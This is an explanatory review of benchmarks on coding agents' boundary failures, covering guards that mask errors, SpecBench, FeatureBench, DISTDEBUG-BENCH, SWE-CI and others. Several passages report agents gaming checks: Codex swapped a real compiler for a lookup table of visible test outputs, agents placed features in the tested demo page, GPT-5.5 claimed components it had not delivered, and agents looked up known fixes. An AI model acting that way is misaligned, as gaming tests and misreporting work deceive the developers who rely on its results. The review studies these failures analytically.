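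So even with information about an edge case, these models often failed to handle it. Prompting them to reason step by step didn't reduce the crashes either. In Java, there were 4,051 crashes with the ordinary prompt and 4,090 with the reasoning prompt.

### Guards that hide a failure

Many developers who use coding agents have the opposite complaint, that the agent checks for things that can't happen, wraps everything in error handling, and returns a harmless-looking default when something goes wrong. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, describes code that compiles and passes its tests but, when something fails, keeps running in a degraded state with no sign of it in the output.

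Some unrequested guards are useful. In *AppForge* (2025), a test of whether models can build Android apps, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote code that opens the app's own details page on phones that lack a particular settings screen, so the user still reaches a sensible page.

The trouble starts when the default is a statement about the world that may be false. Suppose the shop's order service asks the payment service whether an order has been paid before it retries a charge. An assistant might write this:

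```python
def already_paid(order_id):
    if not order_id:
        return False
    try:
        reply = payments.find(order_id, timeout=2)
    except Exception:
        return False
    if reply is None:
        return False
    return reply.get("paid", False)
```

The function has four guards, against an empty order number, a failed request, an empty reply and a reply with no "paid" field. It looks careful and will rarely crash, but each guard returns "not paid" when the payment status is unknown, and the order service charges the card whenever it gets that answer. The lookup also goes to the same slow service that caused the retry, so it is most likely to time out when the shop needs it. The customer is then charged twice, despite the added code.

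Here is the same function with no guards at all:

```python
def already_paid(order_id):
    reply = payments.find(order_id, timeout=2)
    return reply["paid"]
```

If the payment service times out, sends an empty reply or leaves out the field, Python raises an error, and the order service stops before it reaches the charge. That is safer for the customer's money, although the order now fails. Good failure handling needs one check, in the code that decides whether to charge:

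```python
try:
    paid = already_paid(order.id)
except TimeoutError:
    order.status = "payment unknown"
    check_later(order)
    return
if not paid:
    charge(order)
```

This code admits that there is a third answer. (It still needs an idempotency key, because the first charge may be running when the payment service truthfully replies "not paid".)

The version with four guards would look the most robust to anyone who counted checks. It would also pass a test that switched off the payment service and required `already_paid` not to crash, and a model trained on tests like that would learn to write the guards. Training on tests could therefore lead to both complaints, missing checks and needless ones. Real tests often don't reach error handling. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found it to be the least tested part of the changes that coding agents submitted.

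Some developers now give their agents a standing instruction to let errors reach the caller and never to invent a default value. That would remove three of the guards above, but the model would still have to add the "payment unknown" status unprompted.

A guard can also be too strict. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes instructions for defensive coding that tell an agent to try empty, negative and oversized inputs, then rerun the valid ones, because a check that rejects a valid case is a new bug. In the shop, an assistant might reasonably add a rule to the payment service that every amount must be greater than zero. The rule would stop negative charges but also reject every order that a voucher had reduced to £0.

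## Experiments on building whole systems: features that work alone and fail together

To look for boundary failures, researchers have had coding agents build whole programs and then tested the features both separately and together.

SpecBench, from May 2026, is the most direct test. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to write 30 programs, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each program, the agent received a written specification, some starter code and the visible tests of single features, but not the held-out tests that combine them. There were 59 visible and 93 held-out tests per program on average, and the reference versions pass them all. The specification says that people will use the features in combination, though no visible test checks this. (Hamblin and colleagues published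 a different benchmark in 2026 that is also called SpecBench.)

### A query that fails

One of the 30 programs is an SQL database, which stores tables and answers queries about them. Suppose one table lists employees and another lists departments, and a user wants to know which departments have more than ten employees:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.department_id = departments.id
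GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

`JOIN` matches each employee with a department, `GROUP BY` collects the matched rows into one group per department, `HAVING` drops the small groups, and `SELECT` picks the columns to show. Agents often wrote a separate handler for each clause, and each handler passed its own visible tests.

This query groups rows by `departments.name`, a column that is available only because of the join. The handlers shared no record of which columns a half-finished query had, so the `GROUP BY` handler couldn't find the column, and the query failed at a boundary between parts of the same program.

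One program built this way passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests:

Δ = 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65, or 65 percentage points

This task has only 11 held-out tests, so the 65 points come from about seven failed tests.

### Larger programs, stronger models and longer searches

Zhao and colleagues did about 2,000 runs with three harnesses. Codex ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode ran several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. None of these models is among the strongest of autumn 2026. Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely.

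The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the value that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference version's lines of code. The abstract gives 28 and omits that the figure describes the worst runs. The kernel's reference version is 73 times as long as the JSON reader's, which corresponds to a rise of about 50 points. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and no held-out test.

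This fits the idea that possible interactions multiply as a system grows, but size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Programming language may also account for some of the trend, because seven of the nine smallest programs are in Python, while the largest are all in C except for one in Go.

Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out test scores. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but this is a crude guide to programming ability. Weaker models scored about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests and much worse on the held-out ones, so a developer who saw only the visible results could hardly have told the models apart. Even strong models had gaps, which were roughly 43–48 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

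Longer searches didn't reliably help either. In each run, an outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code, using one of three search strategies. Linear always continues from the latest version, Autoresearch keeps the version with the best visible score so far, and AIDE tries several branches and expands the most promising. The typical gap grew late in the search with AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter with Autoresearch. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents raised their visible scores by patching individual features without repairing the parts they share.

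Three of the four SpecBench authors also wrote the paper that introduced AIDE, so this isn't an independent comparison. The results don't consistently favor AIDE, though. It produced the best held-out score with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode.

### Is it reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In a clear case from the study, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked them up. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

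Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search strategy, AIDE, selected Codex's lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Such exploits were rare. Many more programs failed the way the SQL database did, and Zhao and colleagues say those agents weren't deliberately reward hacking. Apart from deliberate reward hacking, an agent might leave out the shared record of columns because it can't design one, or because it could but didn't think to. All three causes produce the same Δ, but better visible tests would mainly help an agent that had overlooked something.

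The results for weaker models suggest that ability matters. If most agents were exploiting the tests on purpose, it would be odd for the weaker ones to do it more.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that agents could handle many of the combinations once a test exposed the failures. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other programs it barely changed. Those results look more like a lack of ability.

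This evidence is weaker than it seems, because harder visible tests can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score. A program that passes 100% of the visible tests and 65% of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 points. If harder visible tests cut its visible score to 74%, the gap falls to 9 points even though the program is no better. The held-out scores would show whether the programs improved, but Zhao and colleagues describe this experiment's results only as gaps.

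An earlier version of the study tested asking the model to look for the problem. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the program's own speed, but the real goal was to train a whole AI model faster. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster on its own but training did not speed up.

In some runs, the agent paused to review its work and judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. A 15% chance of a review after each step lowered the failure rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but a 10% or 20% chance left it at about 80%. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting should work, so the improvement may well be luck. Reviewing after every new best score reduced failures to 59.1% on these tasks but raised them from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second set.

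### A compiler that accepts invalid programs

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler built outside SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under constant human supervision and checked it against a standard suite of over 900 C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones.

The compiler passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs that a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a line that stores the word "hello" in a variable for numbers, and a call that passes three values to a function that takes two. The test suite used during development contained only valid programs, so nobody had checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

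According to the published figures, it failed about 50 of 299 held-out tests, and no more than about seven of those failures can have been on valid programs. It must therefore have accepted at least 43 of the 61 invalid programs.

The reported gap of 14.5 points is also probably too small. Half of the held-out tests (150 of 299) came from the same suite that the agents used to develop the compiler, so they weren't really held out. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the rest, which would make the gap about 31 points.

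The same model combined features well when it had hundreds of tests and a supervisor, but handled an unhappy path badly when no test covered it. Feedback seems to explain more of the difference than ability does, at least for that part of the job.

### Adding a feature to existing software

Most developers add to existing software far more often than they write a compiler. In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one feature at a time from 24 widely used Python packages. To find the code to remove, they ran the packages' tests and recorded which functions each feature used. They kept any function that other features needed.

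The agent then had to write the missing feature from a description and the names, inputs and outputs of the functions it had to supply. In a harder version, it had to build the feature without the rest of the package. Each of the 200 tasks involved more than 100 lines of missing code and at least ten tests. An agent solved a task only if its code passed all the tests for the new feature and a sample of tests for the other features.

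Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code solved 11.0% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex solved 12.5%. Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% on SWE-bench, an older benchmark that consists mostly of bug fixes.

All-or-nothing scoring can make an agent look worse than it is. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each of a task's ten independent tests would solve only 11% of such tasks (0.8^10). But Opus 4.5 passed 43% of the new feature's tests on an average task, so strict scoring explains only part of the low result.

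The published scores don't separate features that failed by themselves from features that worked but broke something else, so they are good evidence that agents struggled with large features but weak evidence that the trouble lay in how those features connected to the rest of the system. The models tested also date from late 2025. Zhou and colleagues point out that the best SWE-bench scores rose from below 10% to over 70% within a year, so the 11% score may be a poor guide to how Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would perform.

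### Adding a database

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) studies connections in a more controlled way, by keeping the program's behaviour fixed and adding components. Agents repeatedly built the server for the same blogging site. Each time, the server had to offer the same 19 operations, such as posting an article or deleting a comment, and was tested with the same 291 checks.

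In the simplest version, the agent only had to use a particular web framework, a library that receives web requests and passes them to the program. The researchers then added up to three requirements: dividing the code into four layers, storing data in a particular database, and accessing the database through an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that translates between a program's objects and database rows. Across eight frameworks, these variations gave 80 tasks.

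The table shows the percentage of checks passed for five of the model-harness combinations. The researchers used a subset of 16 tasks for the last three rows to save money.

| Model and harness | Framework only | One more requirement | Two more | Three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
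| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| Kimi K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |

The eight combinations that passed more than half of the checks in the simplest version lost an average of 30 points by the last version. Partial success also rarely produced a finished server. With all three requirements in place, MiniMax-M2.5 passed 78.6% of the checks but met every requirement in only 8.3% of runs.

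How much worse agents get as requirements pile up seems to depend on which requirements are added, although the name "constraint decay" suggests a decline whatever they are. Dente and colleagues compared tasks that differed in only one requirement and found that PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points, the simpler SQLite by 14.3, and the four layers by 9.1. Requiring an ORM lowered scores by 1.5 points in Python and 0.6 in JavaScript, both within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 scored 21 points higher when it had to use an ORM, though with 12 runs at each level this could be chance.

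A database is another component with its own rules, while an ORM mostly changes how the program accesses an existing database. The pattern therefore looks more like difficulty with an added component than a general effect of more instructions.

In about 71% of failed runs, the server started and accepted the right requests but handled them incorrectly. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, nearly half of these logic errors were wrong queries or misuse of the database library.

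For MiniMax-M2.5, half of the 20 logic errors came from one default setting in the web framework Fastify, which refuses certain requests with an empty body. The agent's code for handling these requests was correct, but they never reached it. This is another boundary failure, and sending one such request to the running server would have exposed it.

### When agents can run the tests

If agents fail because they don't find out that a combination of features is broken, giving them the tests should fix the problem. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) tried this with GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The agent had to take an interactive data table written for React, a toolkit for web pages, and rebuild it for Angular, a rival toolkit, as a library that other developers could use in their own pages. It had the working original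 to compare against.

The researchers' 222 tests operated the table in a browser through a small demo page. In six runs the agent couldn't use them. In the other 12 it could run them without limit and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. For half of those 12, the researchers warned in the instructions that the tests were only an aid to development. The table lists the three runs in each condition.

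| | No tests | Tests, with the warning | Tests, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7: tests passed | 177, 165, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 222, 222 |
| Opus 4.7: features missing from the library or unused | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5: tests passed | 148, 166, 173 | 221, 222, 161 | 222, 221, 221 |
| GPT-5.5: features missing from the library or unused | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 3, 4, 3 |

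Without the tests, agents stopped at 67–85% and treated the work as finished. They had written unit tests, but none had tried the table in a browser as a user would. In one Opus 4.7 run, the agent considered a browser test but decided that the unit tests were enough. Every run that used the tests passed at least 221. The run that scored 161 had access to them but never ran them. Both models could build the behaviour missing from the first six runs, so they had lacked feedback rather than ability. The test names also helped by serving as a checklist of behaviours.

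But the tests ran against the demo page, and in seven of the 11 runs that used them, the agent put some of the behaviour in that page instead of in the library. Ma and colleagues examined four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. Sometimes the library had its own sorting code that the demo page never called, and sometimes it had none. The researchers confirmed this by disabling code in the library. When they switched off column resizing in one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a sound Opus 4.7 library made 12 of the 29 fail.

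A developer who installed one of these libraries would find its features untested or missing. In one run, GPT-5.5 put everything in a single 1,758-line file, produced no library, and reported that it had implemented the table's components, sorting, selection and resizing. The order service in the shop example also passed its tests against a stand-in.

Feedback therefore fixed what the tests measured and, in most of these runs, made the rest worse. The instructions stated the requirement for reusable parts in the same words every time. With three runs per condition, the difference between the two models and the apparent effect of the warning on Opus 4.7 are only suggestive.

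Ma and colleagues argue that the agents could check their work but used a suitable check only when someone supplied one. They leave open whether the agents knew that the demo page was only a stand-in for the library or failed to notice.

### How much the feedback has to say

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared telling agents only that something was broken with telling them what was broken. The agents built a small web server and then received 100 rounds of change requests, such as renaming a type of record or adding a rule about when a customer may submit an order. After each round, a program tested the whole server. An agent's score was the number of rounds it got through before the first failure it couldn't repair.

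Without retries, GLM-5 had the highest average of the seven open-weight models, at only 6.2 rounds. Sobal and colleagues then allowed two retries per round and told the agent exactly which checks had failed. With the OpenCode harness, GLM-5 rose from 4.5 rounds to 57.0, roughly the twelvefold gain in the paper's headline.

A twelvefold gain in rounds sounds like a transformation, but small changes in reliability have a large effect on a long streak. If an agent passes each round with probability *p*, it passes on average about

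*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

rounds before failing. An average of 4.5 corresponds to *p* = 82%. Allowing for the limit of 100 change requests, an average of 57 corresponds to about 99%. (This treats all rounds as equally hard, though they get harder as the program grows.)

The researchers also gave the agent two retries but told it only that something had failed. This is like asking a reviewer to look for problems, except that the agent knows there is one. GLM-5 then averaged 10.7 rounds, a success rate of about 91% per round. Knowing that a fault existed cut its failure rate from 18% to 9%, and knowing which fault cut it to about 1%. GLM-5 could repair most of its mistakes once told what they were, but often couldn't find them itself. Qwen3.5-122B depended on the details even more, falling from 39.4 rounds to 2.8 without them.

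Many failures involved bad input. Agents often accepted empty values in required fields, even though the instructions prohibited this. The instructions were always available to them in a file, so this looks more like oversight than missing information.

The benchmark may have a flaw that exaggerates the value of detailed feedback. The instructions require error code 409 when a customer tries to submit an order whose total is zero, which a rule forbids. According to the paper, the tests require 400 in this case, and the two codes are also swapped for another kind of error. This may be a mistake in the write-up. But if the tests do work that way, an agent that followed its instructions would fail them and could learn why only from the detailed feedback.

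Sobal and colleagues didn't test any of the leading closed models. They estimated that one full set of runs would cost about $22,700 with GPT-5.5.

The two studies do not contradict each other. In StaminaBench, the tests sent requests directly to the server the agent had to deliver, so the agent had no demo page to put the behaviour in instead.

### Planning the connections first

All these agents discovered bad connections after writing the code, if at all. ZeroRepo, a system that Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built in *RPG*, instead decides on the connections beforehand by planning the program as a graph. Each node is something the program must do, and the system assigns it to a folder, a file or a function. Each edge records what one part passes to another. In a machine-learning library, for example, an edge might record that the data-loading module passes an array of training data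 to the algorithms.

ZeroRepo then writes the code in an order that follows the edges, so each part exists before another part needs it. It tests each function before moving on, and also tests groups of connected functions. In the SQL database, an edge from `JOIN` to `GROUP BY` could have specified that the `JOIN` result must include a list of its columns.

Luo and colleagues created RepoCraft, a benchmark in which systems had to recreate six well-known Python projects from short descriptions, with the projects' names disguised. They checked the results with 1,052 tasks based on the projects' own tests.

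| System and model | Categories of features covered | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroRepo, o3-mini | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| ZeroRepo, Qwen3-Coder | 75.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.2% | 33.9% |
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 22.0% | 5.1% |
| The original human-written projects | – | 81.0% |

The human-written projects scored only 81.0% because the automatic procedure for finding and testing the right function makes mistakes, so 69.7% is only about 11 points below the practical maximum.

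The same small model, o3-mini, passed 5.1% of the tests in OpenHands and 69.7% in ZeroRepo, so its ability to write code wasn't the only thing limiting it in OpenHands. Part of the difference is that ZeroRepo built many more features, and the tests for a missing feature fail. Assuming the tests were spread evenly over the categories, ZeroRepo with o3-mini passed about 86% of the tests for features it had built, and Claude Code passed about 63% for those it had built.

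It is less clear that the graph caused ZeroRepo's better results, because ZeroRepo also had a catalogue of 1.5 million software features and allowed up to eight rounds of debugging per function. When Luo and colleagues removed the catalogue on one project, ZeroRepo still covered 87.2% of the feature categories, compared with 59.6% for Claude Code. In another experiment, they removed the graph from the step that finds the code to change, and the agent needed about 13 steps instead of 6 during integration testing. Neither experiment measures how much the graph raised the share of tests passed. A version that kept all the testing but planned in ordinary prose would help to separate the graph's effect from the effect of testing.

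Like SpecBench's visible tests, RepoCraft's tests mostly check one algorithm at a time. They would therefore miss many of the failures that ZeroRepo's plan is meant to prevent, where features work alone but fail together.

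## Experiments on existing systems: tracing dependencies, diagnosing faults and making changes

To safely add a retry to the order service, an agent has to find out which other components rely on that service and what behavior they rely on. Other people built those components, and the request rarely describes them. Researchers have tested whether models can work out the structure of such a system, find the cause of a known failure, and change the code without breaking it.

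### Reading the structure

*Coupling* is how much modules depend on one another, and *cohesion* is how closely the parts of one module belong together. Coupling matters more for boundary failures because a change to one module can break any module that depends on it.

In *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code*, Saad, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1 (14, 32 and 70 billion parameters) on code from open-source Java projects. To plant a dependency, they rewrote a class (a unit of Java code) to create a helper itself instead of receiving it from outside. In the shop, this would be an order service that sets up its own connection to one payment company, so that nobody could switch companies without editing the service.

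The easiest task was to confirm or deny a statement about the code. In the hardest, the model saw only the code and had to find the coupled classes. The researchers also added unrelated classes as distractors. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall and was also used in AbsenceBench.

The 70-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of about 0.9 with the most help and no distractors, and 0.59 when it had to find the coupling itself. Adding distractors lowered the latter score to 0.27, a drop of 54%. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.27 would mean that the model missed nearly three quarters of the couplings and that nearly three quarters of those it reported were wrong.

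Distractors quickly increase the number of pairs to check, yet the models wrote shorter reasoning in the open-ended coupling tasks than in the guided ones. Saad and colleagues call this "cognitive shortcutting". Part of the problem may therefore be that the models didn't check the pairs, even if they could have. Distractors affected their judgments of cohesion less, lowering those scores only in the open-ended tasks.

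These results are a poor guide to how well current coding agents perform. The models are small by the standards of 2026, and they had only the code in the prompt to work from. An agent with a search tool could look for every place where one class refers to another, which would expose all the kinds of dependency the researchers planted.

Models do very well when somebody has already extracted the connections between a system's parts. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta, 2026) tested nine models on three systems built with ROS2, a framework for robot software in which programs called nodes exchange messages. The largest system had 40 nodes. The researchers recorded the connections while each system ran, gave the models the resulting map as structured text, and asked 1,230 questions, such as whether one node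 could send messages to another.

In runs from summer 2025, the models averaged 98.22%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly. (This average gives a two-node tutorial example the same weight as the 40-node system. Counting all 11,070 answers equally gives 97.3%.)

Of the 300 wrong answers, 293 were about nodes whose only link was `/parameter_events`, a channel on which every node publishes changes to its settings by default. The models got 30% of those questions wrong. In just over half of the errors, they didn't identify all the channels involved. In 63 cases they listed `/parameter_events` but then ignored it, and in 58 they rejected it as a path between two particular nodes because it was system-wide.

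That last answer is defensible. A developer who asks whether two nodes work together probably doesn't want to hear about a channel that all nodes share, but a developer tracing how a bad setting spread would need to know about it. The map shows only that a message can travel between two nodes, and the questions didn't cover what happens if it arrives late.

### Following a program step by step

An *execution path* is the sequence of statements and branches a program follows for one input. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed 14 models a path through a program and asked for an input that would make the program follow it. The 509 paths came from solutions to programming puzzles and passed through 103 branch points on average. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, finding a correct input for 65.6% of the paths, while GPT-4.1 found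 one for 46.8%.

One wrong branch makes the whole answer wrong, so a model would need to get about 98.2% of branches right to succeed on 40% of paths with 50 branches (0.982^50 ≈ 40%). The best reasoning models stayed above 60% on paths with 10 to 50 branches. On longer paths, all the models mostly fell below 40%.

The models depended heavily on labels showing which way the program went at each branch. Without these labels and a count of loop repetitions, o4-mini's score fell to 20.0%.

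The models were also poor at recognising paths that no input could produce. In a second test, they had to classify 2,010 paths as valid, impossible or ending in a division by zero, and none reached an F1 of 0.4 on the impossible paths. Qwen3-235B had the highest accuracy, at 82.9%, and flagged all 120 faulty programs, but answering "division by zero" every time would also have flagged all 120, with an accuracy of 71.9%. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes found the division by zero, but then kept reasoning and changed its answer to "impossible".

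A model that can do this could probably work out how slow a reply has to be before the order service retries. But Wang and colleagues chose the paths for the models, and each path stayed inside one program. The path to the double charge runs through two programs and the network between them, and a person or model has to think of that path before analyzing it.

### Diagnosing a real fault

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems (systems that run across several machines), including Kafka, Kubernetes and ZooKeeper. An AI agent gets the original bug report, any attached logs and the code from before the fix. It has to identify the blocks of code that caused the failure, which are typically four lines long, but it doesn't have to repair them. Three people independently marked the correct blocks for each bug, using the later fix as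 a guide.

This tests whether an agent can trace an effect back through several components to its cause. It can't measure unprompted detection, because the agent starts from a known failure.

One of the bugs is in ZooKeeper, which keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The servers elect a leader, and a majority of them, called a quorum, is enough to carry on. To shorten interruptions during elections, the developers had made each server keep its data in memory when it shut down its ZooKeeper service and started it again. With three servers, A, B and C, that could go wrong as follows:

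1. C is the leader and writes a change to its log on disk, but A and B restart before they receive it.
2. A and B form a new quorum without the change.
3. C rejoins them. The data it kept in memory doesn't include the change either, so the servers find no difference to correct.
4. C later restarts fully, reads its log from disk and applies the change.
5. C now has a record that A and B lack.

The function that shuts the server down causes the failure by keeping the old data in memory. The function does what its developers wanted, and the code that synchronises the servers works as long as a server's memory matches its disk. This is a boundary failure because the shutdown code breaks that condition.

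The bug report mentions elections and quorums repeatedly, so agents often searched only the folder for quorum code. The shutdown function is in the folder above it. Jiang and colleagues compare two runs of GPT-5.3-Codex that began with similar searches for the retained database. One run moved on to the synchronisation code and blamed that. The other also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", opened the shutdown function and found the cause. (One excerpt from the benchmark marks a second faulty block inside the quorum folder, so that folder may not have been entirely the wrong place to look.)

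### Tunnel vision

Jiang and colleagues call the first run's behaviour *tunnel vision*. The agent soon settles on a plausible explanation close to the symptom and keeps developing it when it should look elsewhere.

To measure this, they checked whether an agent's final diagnosis included either of the first two source files it had opened. It included neither in 26 of 124 runs, so in those runs the agent must have moved on from where it started. This was true of only 9 of the 80 successful runs.

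These figures are consistent with tunnel vision but don't establish it. An agent that opens the right file first has no reason to move on, and this may have happened in many of the successful runs. The 26 runs that moved on succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 72% for the other 98, but harder bugs also require longer searches. Most of the runs (103) used the OpenCode harness, which Jiang and colleagues didn't combine with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models.

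For the main scores, every model used a simple harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, and attempted each bug three times. The table shows six of the 13 models. A bug counts as unstable if the share of correct blocks named varied by more than 20 percentage points between attempts.

| Model | Right files named | Right blocks named | Share of named blocks that were right | Unstable bugs, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
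| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.2% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% | 50.8% | 54.5% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 33 |

The top models are too close to rank, but they are far ahead of o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They also flag a lot of code that isn't at fault. More than half of the blocks Astra named were unrelated to the marked cause, so a developer would still have to check each one.

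Astra did much better when the bug report named a faulty function. Among bugs without a usable stack trace (a list of the function calls in progress when a program crashed), it found 94.8% of the right blocks with such reports and 65.6% when the report named none of the responsible code. Of all 120 reports, with or without a trace, 50 named none of the responsible code.

A diagnosis can score zero and still be reasonable, because developers can often stop a failure in several places. Jiang and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-5.4's zero-scoring diagnoses and judged that four explained the failure correctly but blamed a different but plausible place. The other 16 were wrong or incomplete.

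The bugs are also public, so models may have seen some of them in training. In early runs, agents looked up the fixes in the project's later history. The researchers flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts for signs of such shortcuts. After they removed that history, they flagged only 4.

### Finding the code and understanding it

An agent that misses a cause may never have reached the relevant code, or it may have read the code and drawn the wrong conclusion. Better search tools would mainly help with the first problem.

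Both problems seem to matter for the strongest models. Astra missed 27.4% of the right blocks and 13.9% of the right files, so roughly half of its misses were probably in files that it didn't name at all. For o4-mini, the files account for about 36 of the 58 points it lost. The newer model is better on both counts, but it has improved more at naming the right file than at finding the right block within it. (This split is approximate, since some bugs involve several blocks in one file.)

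An agent may also have read a file without identifying it as faulty. Astra's written explanations mentioned 83.3% of the faulty functions, but its list of suspected faults included only 72.6% of the faulty blocks. In some cases it had probably found the right function and described its part in the failure, but listed something else as the cause.

The harness affects which code an agent finds. GPT-5.2-Codex named 76.7% of the right files in Mini-SWE-Agent and 65.7% in OpenAI's own Codex harness. Its score for code blocks fell by almost the same amount, from 59.5% to 49.9%, which suggests that the additional bugs it missed were mostly in files it no longer named.

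Some misses are due to chance. In another ZooKeeper bug, successful and failed runs opened the same log. The successful runs searched it for "Exception", while others searched for messages about elections and missed the relevant error. If someone could always pick the best of three attempts, Opus 5.5's score would rise from 71.8% to 78.4% and Astra's from 72.6% to 76.5%. More than a fifth of the right blocks would still be missing, so rerunning the agent would only partly fix the problem.

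A wrong diagnosis may be worse than none. Jiang and colleagues tested a repair agent on six bugs with a good diagnosis, a bad one or none, giving it three attempts at each bug in each condition. The agent edited the faulty block in 9 of 18 attempts with the good diagnosis, 2 of 18 with none, and 0 of 18 with the bad one. Six bugs are too few to give reliable rates, but a diagnosis that confidently blames the wrong component could easily lead an agent to edit the wrong code.

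### Changing code without breaking it

When developers ask for a new feature, they expect the existing ones to keep working. This is one of the most common implicit requirements in software. A *regression* is a change that makes a previously passing test fail.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, measured how often agents cause regressions over a long series of changes. The researchers, mostly from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, took 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects. The two versions in a pair were 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart on average, and the agents had to develop the older version until it passed the newer version's tests. (The published release that *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) used has grown to 226 tasks.)

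Two agents, usually running the same model, shared the work. An "architect" read the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and a "programmer" implemented them. The tests then ran again, and the cycle repeated for up to 20 rounds. The requirements described what was still missing, so the programmer mostly had to avoid breaking features that already worked without being told to.

Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than 25% of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than 50%. The results date from March 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and Chen, Xu and colleagues found that each company's newer models consistently scored higher on the study's overall measure.

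The 25% is less alarming when spread over many rounds. If a task takes all 20 rounds, a model with a 7% chance of breaking something in each round will finish only about 23% of its tasks without a regression (0.93^20). The measure also counts a test that fails in one round, even if it passes again in the next. Human developers often break things temporarily during a large change, though they would normally try to fix them before release.

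Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. This is weak evidence that the code was getting harder to change, because 20 coin tosses give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time.

The benchmark's overall score can hide a regression. It measures progress after each round as

progress = (tests passed now − tests passed at the start) ÷ (tests passed by the developers' later version − tests passed at the start)

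and then averages over the rounds. (A separate formula applies if the agent passes fewer tests than at the start.) Suppose the old version passes 100 tests and the developers' later version passes 150. An agent that passes 140 has made 80% of the progress, whether it fixed 40 tests and broke none or fixed 45 and broke 5. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) avoids this by scoring new features and safe changes separately. Its measure of safety is the share of changed test results that changed for the better, which would be 100% for the first agent and 90% for the second.

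### Building on an agent's own mistakes

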